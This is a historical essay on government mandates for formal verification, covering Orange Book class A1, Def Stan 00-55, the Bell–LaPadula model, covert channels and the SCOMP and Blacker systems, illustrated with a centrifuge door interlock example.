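# Government mandates for formal verification: the Orange Book's class A1, Def Stan 00-55, and what they imply for AI

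## What it means for a government to require formal verification

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer program, or its specification, has a stated property. Most software is trusted because people have run it, watched what it does and fixed what went wrong. Two defence ministries have asked for more than that. The US Department of Defense (1985) reserved class A1, the top rating in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (the Orange Book), for products with a verified design. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), known as Defence Standard 00-55 or Def Stan 00-55, required formal methods for software on which lives depend. Neither rule is in force today in its original form, but they matter again because some researchers now want governments to require proofs of safety for AI systems.

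People in this history used "proof" to mean different things, and this caused much of the later trouble. One small machine is enough to show the differences.

### Specifying a door

Take an industrial centrifuge with a door, a motor and a bolt. The safety requirement in English is that the door must never be unlocked while the machine runs. Two facts describe the machine's state, *running* and *locked*, and each is either true or false. The requirement then becomes a formula:

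    running ⇒ locked

(If the machine is running, the door is locked.) Of the four possible states, only one breaks the rule: running true, locked false.

A formal specification is a description of what a system must do, in a notation with exact mathematical meaning. Here is one for the "unlock" operation, where a prime marks a value after the operation has finished:

    unlock:
      if running = false:  locked' = false   and  running' = running
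      if running = true:   locked' = locked  and  running' = running

So pressing the unlock button opens a stopped machine and does nothing to a running one. An English manual might say only "press the button to open the door" and leave the programmer to decide what happens when the machine is running. The notation makes that case obvious. It does not specify *how* the machine should do any of this, which is up to the programmer.

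The machine needs three more operations. *Lock* sets locked to true, *stop* sets running to false, and *start* sets running to true if the door is locked and otherwise does nothing. None of them changes anything else. The machine begins stopped and locked.

Writing a formal specification is already a formal method, even without proof. *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) uses the term for mathematically precise notations that allow engineers to "specify and to reason about systems". A ministry could require suppliers to write formal specifications without requiring proofs, so a rule about "formal methods" is ambiguous until its drafters specify how much proof they want.

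### Design proof and code proof

The Department of Defense's glossary splits formal verification into "design verification" and "implementation verification". *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of computer security in the US military, uses the plainer names "design proof" and "code proof".

A design proof shows that the specification has the required property. For the door, the proof works by induction. It first shows that the property holds in the starting state, then shows, for each operation, that if the property holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. If both steps succeed, no sequence of button presses, however long, can reach the forbidden state.

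Each of these statements is a proof obligation, meaning the developer must prove it before a step in the development counts as correct. The door has five, one for the starting state and one for each operation, and none is harder to prove than the one for *unlock*. To prove that one, suppose running ⇒ locked holds before the press. If the machine is stopped, it is still stopped afterwards, and the formula holds because it only constrains running machines. If the machine is running, the door was locked by assumption and the operation changes nothing, so the door stays locked.

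Security researchers used the same kind of argument about protecting secrets. In the 1970s David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the Mitre Corporation, modelled a computer that holds files at several levels of classification. Their central theorem, as MacKenzie and Pottinger describe it, is that a system stays secure if it starts secure and every change of state respects the access rules.

Failed proofs are often useful because they can show the designer a mistake before anyone has written a program. Suppose the designer had forgotten the second line of the specification, so that *unlock* always opens the door. The obligation for *unlock* then has no proof, and the attempt fails at an identifiable state, where the machine is running, the door is locked, and somebody presses the button.

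A code proof shows that a program does what its specification says. Here is a program for *unlock*:

    procedure Unlock
        if not motor_on then
            bolt := open

The proof must first define how the program's variables correspond to the specification's. Here, *running* means that motor_on is true, and *locked* means that the bolt is closed. The proof then covers each path through the program. If the motor is off, the program opens the bolt and leaves the motor off, which matches the first line of the specification. If the motor is on, the program does nothing, which matches the second. Combined with the design proof, this shows that the program itself has the safety property, provided that the other three procedures are proved in the same way and no other code can move the bolt or switch on the motor.

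If the word "not" were deleted from the program, the door would open only when the machine was running, but the design proof would still be valid. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built one of the leading automatic theorem provers, made this complaint in 1985. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote them calling reliance on design proof alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". Boyer and Moore most distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote the specification and proved things about that specification.

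Peter Neumann, of the research institute SRI International, argued that code proofs are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, so the quickest benefit comes from looking for design flaws. He also thought it unrealistic to prove a system from top to bottom, because by the time an evaluation ends the vendor is three or four versions ahead.

Both sides are right about the door example. Only a code proof catches the missing "not", but catching the missing line in the specification takes a design proof, because a code proof would confirm that the program implements the bad design. Boyer and Moore disagreed with Neumann about whether doing only one of these proofs is worthwhile. Class A1 of the Orange Book required the one Neumann favoured, a proof about the design, and only an informal demonstration that the program matched it.

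### What both proofs leave out

Suppose the centrifuge has both proofs. An operator presses stop, the motor cuts out, and the bolt opens while the drum is still turning at several hundred revolutions a minute.

The proofs were valid, but they used "the motor is on" as the definition of "running", and that was the wrong property. No further proof about the program would have exposed the mistake, because it was made in translating what people need into a formula. Jones and Thomas, who believe formal methods are essential for high-quality software, still call the question of whether a specification meets its users' needs "a huge challenge".

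A less obvious gap lies in what the specification doesn't mention. Consider this version of the program:

    procedure Unlock
        bolt := open
        if motor_on then
            bolt := closed

The specification describes only the states before and after the operation. This program satisfies it, so a code proof would succeed. But when the machine is running, the bolt springs open for an instant each time somebody presses the button. Timing can also make the original program fail. If another part of the system can start the motor between the test and the movement of the bolt, the door can open while the machine is running. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that this cannot happen.

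The code proof concerns the text that the programmer wrote, but the machine executes instructions that a compiler (the program that translates source text for the processor) produced from it. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Hardware can also fail. If a relay welds shut, for example, the variable motor_on can be false while current flows. The Department of Defense listed compiler and hardware correctness under the heading "Beyond Class (A1)", among the improvements it judged mostly beyond the technology of the day.

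Somebody will eventually tape down the door sensor because it slows the shift. Jones and Thomas treat people, like hardware, as faulty components that a dependable system has to tolerate. The 1991 British standard explicitly limited its scope to the development of safety-critical software and did not deal with the safety of the whole system.

A proof guarantees a result only if its assumptions hold. The proof that the door is never unlocked while the machine runs assumes that the variables match the real machine, that nothing interferes partway through, and that the compiler and hardware work correctly. The Department of Defense's definition of a formal security model requires a proof that the system stays secure "if all assumptions required by the model hold". Attackers look for assumptions that fail, and may use a covert channel, which passes information through a side effect, such as timing,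 that the access rules do not cover.

### Why testing is no substitute

For the toy door, testing would do. Four states and four operations make sixteen cases, and a technician could try them all before lunch.

Real controllers read sensors, and two 32-bit readings have 2^64 possible combinations, about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing each combination once, at a million tests a second, would take roughly 585,000 years. If the program's behaviour depends on earlier inputs, testers would have to try sequences of readings as well. In 1970 a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation told the US Defense Science Board that it was "impossible to exhaustively test for every conceivable set of conditions" in an operating system. Testers therefore check only a sample of cases, whereas the proof for *unlock* covered every possible state. It divided the states into "running" and "not running" and gave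 an argument for each group that applies to all its members.

Testing only samples a system's behavior, and this evidence is weakest when the system faces an opponent. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount the view of Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer who pushed hard for mathematical models of security. The Air Force's "tiger teams" of friendly attackers always seemed to break into the systems they tried, even after expensive repairs. Schell reasoned that if a team had failed to break in, it might only have lacked skill or imagination.

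But unlike either proof, a test runs the compiled program on the real processor with a real bolt. The first tester to pull the door open straight after pressing stop will notice that the drum is still spinning. Class A1 therefore required thorough testing, including attempts to penetrate the system, as well as the proof.

Proof and testing both provide assurance, the grounds for confidence that a system does what its makers claim, as distinct from the functions it offers. Two centrifuges may have identical interlocks, but if one has a proof and a test record behind it and the other has only the vendor's word, their assurance is very different. The Orange Book drew this distinction between class A1 and the class below it, B3. Systems in both classes had the same security functions, but the additional mathematics required for A1 gave greater assurance.

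### A law, a contract condition or a rating

A government that wants proof has three instruments.

A government can pass a law requiring formal verification. Such a law applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they sell to the state, and anyone who ignores it faces a regulator or a court. If the law covered the centrifuge's interlock, every maker would need a proof, including those who sell only to private laboratories.

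A government can make formal verification a condition of its own contracts. The condition binds suppliers who sign, for the equipment in that contract, and the ministry can enforce it commercially by refusing delivery or withholding payment. A maker who dislikes the condition can decline the work. Officials can drop it from one project to the next without asking a legislature.

A government can also publish criteria and award a rating to products that meet them. Vendors don't have to apply, and those that don't lose only the customers who insist on the rating, so the criteria influence vendors only as much as buyers insist on them.

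Def Stan 00-55 was a contract condition. In April 1989, a member of the UK Parliament named Morley asked whether industry would be bound by the draft standard. A minister, Mr Sainsbury, said in a written answer that the Ministry of Defence had started work on it because no adequate standard existed for safety-related software in defence equipment (Hansard, 1989). According to a notice in a companion standard on safety management, *DEF STAN 00-56 (PART 1)/4*, the ministry wrote that standard solely for itself and its contractors "in the execution of contracts", and compliance relieves nobody of obligations under legislation or common law. Still, Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, observed that 00-55 mandated formal methods in "a large, influential UK industrial sector".

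Class A1 was a rating in the Orange Book, which required Department of Defense offices to use its criteria whenever they evaluated the security of systems for classified or other sensitive information. For manufacturers, the book was guidance on what to build. It was also meant as a basis for purchase specifications, so a buyer could turn the rating's requirements into contract terms. The National Computer Security Center, the part of the National Security Agency that evaluated products, published a guideline to help program managers write those requirements into their requests for proposals.

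A mandate here means a government rule that makes formal methods a condition of a contract or an official rating. The Orange Book's class A1 and Def Stan 00-55 were both mandates in this sense, though neither was a law.

### Dates

- **February 1970:** Ware's task force reports on the security of shared computers.
- **October 1972:** A US Air Force panel under James Anderson proposes a small "security kernel" to check every access to data, as MacKenzie and Pottinger relate.
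- **August 1983:** The Department of Defense issues the Orange Book, by the National Computer Security Center's account.
- **December 1985:** The Department of Defense reissues the Orange Book as a departmental standard.
- **5 April 1991:** The UK Ministry of Defence issues Def Stan 00-55 as an interim standard.
- **1 August 1997:** Issue 2, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), supersedes the interim standard.
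- **29 April 2005:** The ministry declares Def Stan 00-55 obsolete, according to Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*.
- **January 2014:** Jolliffe reports the decision to bring the standard back.

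## What a vendor had to prove for Orange Book class A1

In the 1960s the US military protected secrets on its computers mainly by locking the computer room. Jobs ran one after another, and people collected their output later. Time-sharing ended that arrangement by letting many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data together in its memory.

According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, the Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 the command wanted one computer to handle both kinds of work while staff with no security clearance continued to use it. Willis Ware's task force reported that year that nobody could build such a system safely with the technology of the time.

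The Air Force could not mix users and data of different classifications on one machine, and James Anderson's panel took up the problem for it in 1972. MacKenzie and Pottinger report the panel's estimate that this was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. The panel proposed a security kernel, the part of an operating system that would act as a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data against a list of permitted accesses. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

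Proof looked feasible because a kernel could be small. Nobody could verify a whole operating system, but a demonstration kernel that Mitre built for the Air Force had only about 1,000 instructions. Schaefer, who became chief scientist of the government centre that wrote the Orange Book, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that many researchers claimed a system with a correct kernel would be secure even if an adversary wrote everything else. To prove this, they needed an exact definition of "secure".

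### No read up, no write down

Bell and LaPadula supplied the definition that the Orange Book's authors later relied on. Their model has subjects, which are programs running on behalf of users, and objects, such as files. Each has a level, written L(s) for a subject and L(o) for an object. A level has a rank (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and a set of categories, such as {nuclear}. One level dominates another if its rank is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories:

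    (r1, C1) ≥ (r2, C2)   means   r1 ≥ r2  and  C1 ⊇ C2

The two main rules are then:

    s may read o    only if   L(s) ≥ L(o)     (no read up)
    s may write o   only if   L(o) ≥ L(s)     (no write down)

Bell and LaPadula called these the simple security property and the *-property, pronounced "star property". Two levels can be incomparable. For example, a Top Secret user without the nuclear category can't read a Secret nuclear file.

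Suppose that an officer named Reyes has a Secret clearance and a clerk named Cole has none, so his level is Unclassified. The computer holds a Secret flight plan, *route*, and an Unclassified duty list, *roster*. Neither file has any categories. The rules permit the following:

| | Read *route* | Write *route* | Read *roster* | Write *roster* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes (Secret) | yes | yes | yes | no |
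| Cole (Unclassified) | no | yes | yes | yes |

Two entries look odd. Cole may write to a file that he can't read, because adding information to a secret file doesn't reveal its contents. He might ruin the flight plan, but the rules protect only secrecy. Reyes, the more trusted of the two, can't edit the duty list.

The no-write-down rule stops Reyes from writing to *roster* because a program she runs might be a Trojan horse, which does something useful while secretly doing something else. Suppose Cole writes a tool for formatting rosters and Reyes runs it. The tool acts with her authority, so it can read *route*. If it could also write to *roster*, it could copy the flight plan there for Cole to read. The rule blocks the copy without anyone having to inspect the tool. When Reyes wants to edit the roster, she logs in at the Unclassified level, where no program she runs can read *route*.

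Ordinary file permissions, which let users decide who may see their files, don't give this protection. Schaefer points out that any program allowed to read one file and write to another can copy the first into the second. The Orange Book kept such permissions as an additional control, called discretionary access control, and called the rules based on levels mandatory access control.

Mandatory access control was awkward to use in an earlier system, ADEPT-50, which the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s. ADEPT-50 gave each new or modified file the highest security level of anything the user had opened in that session. It also limited access to the file to people who had access to everything else the user had opened. Schaefer says this soon left only the user with access, and military staff found it confusing and frustrating.

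Bell and LaPadula's central result, the Basic Security Theorem, concerns a system S(R, D, W, z0), where R is the set of possible requests, D the decisions, W the rules that govern changes of state, and z0 the starting state. The system is secure if z0 is secure and every change W allows respects the two rules above and the discretionary permissions. By 1979 Schell, who had commissioned the Anderson study, was telling an Air Force audience that such theorems made a kernel's design "penetration-proof".

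### System Z

In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described System Z, which satisfies the theorem but protects nothing. It responds to any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest security level.

Suppose Cole asks System Z for the flight plan. The system relabels everything as Unclassified, including *route*, and then checks whether L(Cole) ≥ L(*route*). Both are now Unclassified, so the check succeeds and Cole reads the plan. The system started in a secure state, and every access in the new state obeys the rules. By induction, every state it reaches is secure under those rules.

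The trick works because the two rules judge each state by the labels in force at that moment, and neither restricts who may change a label. Defenders of the model reply that relabelling was never one of its permitted moves. They add a condition, usually known as tranquility, that levels stay fixed while the system runs:

    L'(x) = L(x)   for every subject and object x

System Z violates this condition at its first step. The Orange Book's rationale includes a similar, informally worded rule that nobody may change labels arbitrarily or store data under a lower label without authorisation.

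MacKenzie and Pottinger call the question of whether System Z refutes the model controversial and do not resolve it. The reply does defend the model for a system whose labels never change. But much of McLean's point stands, because somebody had to notice the missing condition without any help from the theorem. Real military systems also sometimes have to declassify information. A designer who relaxes tranquility to allow this has to specify which label changes are legitimate, and a proof by induction cannot settle that.

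### Programs that must break the rules

The rules are also too strict for a working computer. For example, the program that manages printing needs a Top Secret level to read a Top Secret document, but the no-write-down rule then forbids it to send anything to a printer queue for Secret or Unclassified work. Designers could give each level separate printing machinery, but in practice they made the print program a trusted subject, which may ignore the no-write-down rule because its makers vouch that it will never mix information of different levels. Backup programs and network interfaces need the same privilege.

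A verifier who has shown that the kernel enforces the rules must also show, for every trusted subject, that a hostile program sending it requests can't make it misuse its exemption.

Covert channels are harder to deal with, because no program breaks a rule. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe one that needs only a file lock. Most systems don't let one user change a file while another is reading it. Suppose Reyes has run Cole's Trojan horse at the Secret level, where it can read *roster* but can't write to it. Once a second, Cole's own program tries to change *roster*. It records a 1 if the attempt fails because the Trojan horse is reading the file, and a 0 if the attempt succeeds. At one bit a second, sending a 56-bit encryption key takes less than a minute, and sending a page of 2,000 characters at eight bits each takes about four and a half hours.

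This is a storage channel, because the lock stores the signal. In a timing channel, the high-level program signals by changing how long something takes, for example by keeping the processor busy until a chosen moment. Designers could close some channels by giving each user a simulated private copy of a shared resource, but this often slowed the machine badly. The developers of a kernel for IBM's System/370 concluded that they could only reduce covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

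Some parts of an operating system, such as the scheduler that shares out processor time, have to see activity at every security level, and Schaefer writes that nobody could verify directly that these parts leaked nothing. Researchers therefore began calling systems "trusted" instead of "secure". They also replaced "security kernel" with "trusted computing base", meaning all the hardware and software on which a system's security depends, including trusted subjects. In Schaefer's view, adopting the new term meant giving up Anderson's demand for a simple mechanism, which had made proof look feasible.

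### Drafting the classes

The Air Force's programme to build a kernel-based system collapsed in 1976 for lack of funding. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, who ran computer security policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the approach. Lipner, who sat on the Anderson panel, describes a shift from paying contractors to build secure systems towards publishing criteria that commercial vendors could build to.

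In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of Mitre drafted a scale with seven levels, from 0 to 6. The Department of Defense set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency in 1981, and a small group there turned her scale into the Orange Book. Within the group, Anne-Marie Claybrook of Mitre proposed letting developers pick requirements from a menu to suit each application. Schell, by then the centre's deputy director, argued that procurement officers needed a single ordered scale because they know how to specify purchases but can't compare technical designs. The group adopted Schell's approach, and Dan Edwards, another member, modelled the labels on bond ratings.

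The first draft, in a powder-blue cover, appeared on 24 May 1982, and the authors promised a final version that October. Comments filled file drawers. White and olive drafts followed, and the orange one came out on 15 August 1983. Schaefer lists the systems that the drafters had in mind for each class:

| Class | Main addition | Example in the drafters' minds |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: the product failed to qualify for a higher class | None |
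| C1 | Logins, and permissions that users set on their own files | Unix |
| C2 | Records of what each individual did | Add-on packages for IBM's MVS |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules for a defined set of users and files | GCOS, an older operating system with security added |
| B2 | Mandatory rules for everything visible outside the trusted computing base; attention to covert channels | The commercial version of Multics |
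| B3 | Strict separation of security code from other code | The redesigned Multics that the Air Force never finished |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, verified against the security model | Honeywell's SCOMP and three other kernel projects |

### The A1 requirements

A vendor seeking A1 started from a formal model of its security policy, such as Bell and LaPadula's, with a proof that the model was consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy. Class B3 already required a proven model, but a B3 vendor described the design in English and gave only a "convincing argument" that it agreed with the model.

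Class A1 added the formal top-level specification, a mathematical description of the trusted computing base as seen from outside. It had to cover every effect, exception and error message, and any hardware whose behaviour shows at the interface. The vendor kept the English description as well. One entry in a much simplified specification might look like this, where *reading* is the set of pairs (s, o) in which subject s has file o open for reading:

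    open_for_reading(s, o):
      if o does not exist:     reading' = reading
                               result = "no such file"
      else if L(s) ≥ L(o):     reading' = reading ∪ {(s, o)}
                               result = "ok"
      else:                    reading' = reading
                               result = "access denied"

The vendor then had to show that the specification was consistent with the model. For this operation, this means proving that if every pair in *reading* obeys the no-read-up rule beforehand, every pair in *reading'* obeys it afterwards. Only the middle case adds a pair, and only when L(s) ≥ L(o), so the rule still holds.

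The operation still leaks information. A Trojan horse running at the Secret level can create or delete a Secret file called *signal*. When Cole's program tries to open *signal*, it gets "access denied" if the file exists and "no such file" if it doesn't, so each attempt leaks one bit. An analyst can find this channel only because the specification includes the error messages. Returning the same message in both cases closes it.

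The drafters asked for formal techniques in this step "where verification tools exist" and accepted informal ones elsewhere. The evidence had to match the state of the art for the tool the vendor chose from the centre's endorsed list. The three tools on that list were Gypsy, from the University of Texas; the Hierarchical Development Methodology, from SRI; and the Formal Development Methodology, from the System Development Corporation. The standard of proof therefore depended on the tools, which were weak. Honeywell's verifiers found them slow and sometimes unable to process a complex specification, and did much of the work on SCOMP by hand.

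Walker thought the endorsement system held verification tools back. Their makers had to convert them to run on Multics, the evaluation centre's operating system, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. Export controls then restricted who could use them. The National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (1989), written for vendors of such tools, appeared more than three years after the Orange Book became a Defense Department standard.

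The formal work stopped at the specification. The vendor had to show "using informal techniques" that each element of the specification corresponded to an element of the trusted computing base. In practice, somebody went through the source code and recorded which parts implemented which operation. The vendor also had to clearly describe internal mechanisms that the specification left out, such as the registers that map memory. A team that knew the implementation thoroughly then analysed and attacked it. The evaluators accepted no design flaws and at most a few correctable coding errors.

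The vendor had to use formal methods to search the design for covert channels, although informal methods were allowed for timing channels. It had to measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of every channel it found and justify leaving any of them open.

The last two requirements guarded against changes after the proof. The vendor had to keep the model, both specifications, the source code, the running object code and the test records under configuration control for the life of the product, so that they stayed consistent with one another. It also needed a tool to compare each new version with the old one and confirm that only the intended changes had been made. For trusted distribution, it had to give customers a way to check that their copy matched the master exactly, because an attacker could otherwise replace the copy in transit.

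### Why class A2 disappeared

Nibaldi's scale had gone further, requiring proof of the design at level 4, proof of the source code at level 5, and analysis of the object code the compiler produces at level 6. The powder-blue draft kept a version of this as class A2, "Verified Implementation", which required a machine-checkable demonstration that the program conformed to its verified specification. The drafters named no example for A2 and called it well beyond the state of the art.

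Class A2 lasted until January 1983. Schaefer explains that the group then removed it because nobody could reach it and the centre would have to redefine it if code proof ever became practical. A page headed "Beyond Class (A1)" replaced it. MacKenzie and Pottinger say that people still expected the centre to add A2 eventually, but it never did.

The projects of the 1970s gave the drafters good reason for doubt. A team at the University of California at Los Angeles stopped after verifying 35 to 40 percent of a Unix kernel. SRI spent seven years on its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) and produced a 400-page formal specification. In 1980 the team suggested that the initials might better stand for "potentially secure operating system".

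Later figures show what code proof would have cost. One of the few early successes was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of over 4,000 lines that its developers verified with Gypsy. In 1987 William Young and John McHugh used it to estimate that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and they put the number of such specialists at probably fewer than 200. For a kernel of 10,000 lines:

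    10,000 lines ÷ 6 lines a day ≈ 1,700 person-days
    10,000 lines ÷ 2 lines a day = 5,000 person-days

At 220 working days a year, that is roughly 8 to 23 person-years. Ten specialists could have finished in about nine months to a little over two years. All 200, doing nothing else, could have verified between 9 and 26 such kernels a year.

The estimate is probably optimistic, because it extrapolates from one smaller program and assumes that difficulty grows only in proportion to length. Real trusted computing bases were also bigger. SCOMP had about 10,000 lines in its kernel and another 10,000 of trusted software outside it, which doubles the estimate. The Digital Equipment Corporation's kernel for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements. Counting each statement as a line, the same rate gives 38 to 114 person-years for a single version of the product.

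### The dispute over design proof

With A2 gone, a vendor could earn the top rating without proving anything about its program. Boyer and Moore condemned this practice as a travesty. They also rejected the defence that formal specifications at least gave the government better documentation. Their complaint has force because the Orange Book credited A1 systems with a "high degree of assurance that the TCB [trusted computing base] is correctly implemented", although the vendor's only evidence for the implementation was the informal mapping, the tests and the configuration records.

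On Autodin II, a Defense Department network that the department later cancelled, programmers at the System Development Corporation could not understand the formal specifications that colleagues handed them. The company then gave the job of writing specifications to skilled mathematicians, who worked apart from the programmers, but the code changed faster than the specification. The team ended up writing the specification from the code.

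That outcome also weakens Neumann's case for design proof, because a specification written after the code can't expose a flaw before programmers build it in.

The company did better on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network. It taught the programmers the formal notation, trained the verifiers on the programming tools, and had the verifiers read the design documents and the code. On average, the team wrote and proved its specifications about three times before they were detailed enough but still manageable to prove. This is the developers' own account, but it suggests that an informal mapping between specification and code can work if the same people read both. The Orange Book did not forbid Boyer and Moore's worst case, in which two unrelated teams work in parallel, but a vendor could avoid it.

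Neumann's stronger argument is about where to put scarce effort. Code could be proved at only two to six lines a day, so a vendor could do a lot of work just to show that its code matched a bad design. Design proof also took a lot of work. Digital's formal specification for the VAX kernel would have run to more than 12,000 lines if the company had finished it.

His argument also applies to the security model. A design proof compares a specification with that model, so it is of little use if the model is wrong. A vendor who had specified System Z could have proved it consistent with the two Bell–LaPadula rules.

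## The systems built for class A1

Four systems are on record as having earned the A1 rating.

| System | Maker | Purpose | Year of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | Honeywell | A computer for handling data at several classifications | 1984 or 1985 |
| Blacker | System Development Corporation | Devices to secure the Defense Data Network | 1991 |
| MLS LAN | Boeing | A local-area network for data at several classifications | Early 1990s |
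| Gemini Trusted Network Processor | Gemini Computers | A network processor with its own security kernel | 1994 |

Lipner's table of ratings from 1984 to 1998 also has four A1 entries, but they may not be these four. The National Security Agency (NSA) listed evaluated products in its catalogue of security products and services, but Blacker was a government programme that could not be ordered from a catalogue. The table may therefore omit Blacker and count two versions of another product. Either way, a system reached A1 about once every four years.

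Accounts also differ on whether SCOMP got its rating in 1984 or 1985. MacKenzie and Pottinger give 1985, which is also the date on the government's evaluation report, *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* (Padilla and Benzel, 1985). The difference may arise because NSA sometimes published a report long after it had finished the evaluation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*, last updated in 1999.

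### Honeywell's SCOMP

The Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) ran its own operating system, the SCOMP Trusted Operating Program. According to Padilla and Benzel, it enforced mandatory and discretionary access control, kept extensive audit records, and gave users a trusted path, a connection to the operating system that no program can fake.

The trusted path protects against an attack that access rules can't stop. Suppose Cole writes a program that draws a copy of the login screen on a shared terminal and records whatever the next person types. Reyes sits down and types her password. With a trusted path, she first presses a key that always connects her to the real operating system. Cole's program can't intercept the key, so the fake screen disappears before she enters her password.

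SCOMP's security depended on roughly 20,000 lines of code, half in the kernel, which was written in Pascal, and half in trusted software written in C.

The proof covered the specification and none of this code. Even so, Terry Benzel, who co-wrote the evaluation report, described the effort in 1985 as "very large", partly because the weak tools left so much to do by hand. Where the tool failed, the evidence for the design was an analyst's careful reading. That evidence is weaker than "formally verified" suggests, because a tired analyst can miss a case that a theorem prover would not skip.

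The evaluators Padilla and Benzel wrote that every implementation flaw found in extensive testing had been corrected, but that they could not guarantee the system was free of others. The Orange Book used much more confident language about class A1.

C. Bonneau, whom Pottinger interviewed in 1993, said SCOMP sold "under 30" machines and never broke even. Verification costs the same however many machines are sold, so it adds more to the price of each when there are few buyers. If the formal work and the evaluation together cost $3 million (an invented figure), they would add $100,000 to the price of each machine across 30 machines, but $1,000 across 3,000.

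Honeywell then had to decide whether to seek an A1 rating for the system's successor, which would run on newer and more sophisticated hardware. The company asked its marketing staff how much larger the market would be with an A1 rating than with B3, the class below. They answered, "at best, you are maybe looking at 5 percent". For a product that sold as poorly as the original, 5 percent would have been one or two machines. Honeywell decided to do no more formal work and aimed for B3.

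The figure is a marketing department's guess, which one person recalled some years later. But Honeywell knew better than any other firm what an A1 rating cost, and it had met the customers. By choosing B3, which offered the same security functions, Honeywell gave up only the formal specification, the proof about it, and the other extra assurance that came with A1. It had concluded that nearly everyone who wanted the machine would buy it without that assurance.

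Other vendors also stopped short of A1. By 1999, according to NSA, the ratings of evaluated Unix products ranged from C2 to B3.

### Blacker

The System Development Corporation began work in 1984 on Blacker, an integrated set of devices meant to secure the Defense Data Network. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after what Clark Weissman of the company called five years of very detailed evaluation. The government's evaluation therefore took up most of the project's seven years and overlapped with development.

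The company had used separate teams of programmers and verifiers on Autodin II, where, Weissman told Pottinger, the programmers treated formal specifications "like code, not math". On Blacker, it applied that lesson by training each group in the other's methods and making the verifiers responsible for quality control on all the specifications and design documents, and later on the code. Weissman credits the many hours the verifiers spent reading with uncovering problems early.

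Suppose a specification closes the *signal* channel to Cole by returning the same error message for secret and missing files. A programmer who doesn't know the reason adds a clearer message for missing files. The design proof remains valid and the program passes its ordinary tests, but Cole can again tell secret files from missing ones. A verifier who reads the code and knows why the specification has only one message could catch the change.

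This arrangement made the mapping between specification and code more trustworthy, but the mapping was still informal. The arrangement also depended on finding verifiers willing to read a lot of code.

The specifications themselves took several attempts. Weissman described a "delicate balance" between the level of detail, the number of invariants and the difficulty of the proofs. An invariant is a property that must hold in every state, such as "no subject has a file open above its level". A proof by induction needs one proof obligation per invariant for the starting state and one per invariant for each operation. For an imaginary system with 30 operations and 10 invariants:

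    starting state:   10 invariants                  =  10
    operations:       30 operations × 10 invariants  = 300
    total                                            = 310 proof obligations

Adding detail makes each of these harder. If every operation has three outcomes (success, "no such file" and "access denied"), the 300 obligations for the operations become 900 cases. Leaving out the error messages would remove most of the extra cases but also hide the channel that Cole's program uses. After several rounds of rewriting, Weissman still called finding the right level of detail an art.

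#### What the proof left out

Blacker had to keep data of different classifications apart (computer security) and protect messages in transit (communications security, the NSA's older work on codes and ciphers). The design proof covered only the computer security.

The Bell–LaPadula model doesn't fit the second job. A device that encrypts Secret messages and sends them across a network that outsiders can tap must read Secret data and write to a place that uncleared people can read, which the no-write-down rule forbids. A designer can exempt the device from the rule by making it a trusted subject, but the exemption is safe only if the cipher is strong and the device never sends a message unencrypted. The model's two access rules can't establish either condition.

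Computer security researchers had also hoped for a different kind of guarantee, systems that nobody could penetrate, while cryptographers usually settled for a very small probability that an enemy would break the code. A single proof covering both would have needed a model that combined them. Weissman's team considered a combined policy but found no earlier example of a formally specified communications security design in practice. They concluded that a combined policy went beyond both the A1 requirements and the state of the art, and that Blacker was a product to deliver rather than a research project.

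Even within computer security, the model was awkward to apply to a network. On a single computer, the program is the subject and the file is the object. A network message contains data, like a file, but like a program it may also carry a request for the receiving machine to act on. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that it isn't always clear what counts as a subject and what as an object. Weissman's team often had to go back to first principles.

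Secrecy was a further problem. Cryptographers classify their designs because even general features of an encryption device can help an enemy, whereas the computer security researchers wanted as many colleagues as possible to look for mistakes. As a compromise, Blacker's managers kept the formal specifications of the whole system unclassified, though for official use only, and classified those of the individual devices as Secret or higher. Most of the staff had only a Secret clearance. Weissman gave a paper on the project at a 1988 conference, but permission to release it was withdrawn and he couldn't publish it until 1992. Others attempting A1 in those years therefore lacked the most useful account of how to do it.

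Blacker was rated A1 as a network security system, but the proof didn't show that its encryption kept messages secret, so the rating meant less than a buyer might assume. Still, Blacker is the best evidence that a firm could meet the A1 requirements on a large project while keeping the formal work connected to the engineering. It also had an advantage over SCOMP because the Defense Department needed it for a particular network.

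### Gemini and Boeing

Blacker used some existing software. According to *GemSeal Guard*, a product paper for a later security device, the NSA used a kernel called GEMSOS in Blacker to manage and distribute encryption keys. GEMSOS was also the kernel of the Gemini Trusted Network Processor, which Gemini Computers submitted separately for evaluation. The evaluation report for version 1.01 dates from 1994.

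Reusing a kernel was a sensible response to the costs that made SCOMP fail, because a vendor could spread the expense of verifying the kernel's design across several products. The Gemini kernel ran in at least three: the network processor, Blacker and the GemSeal device.

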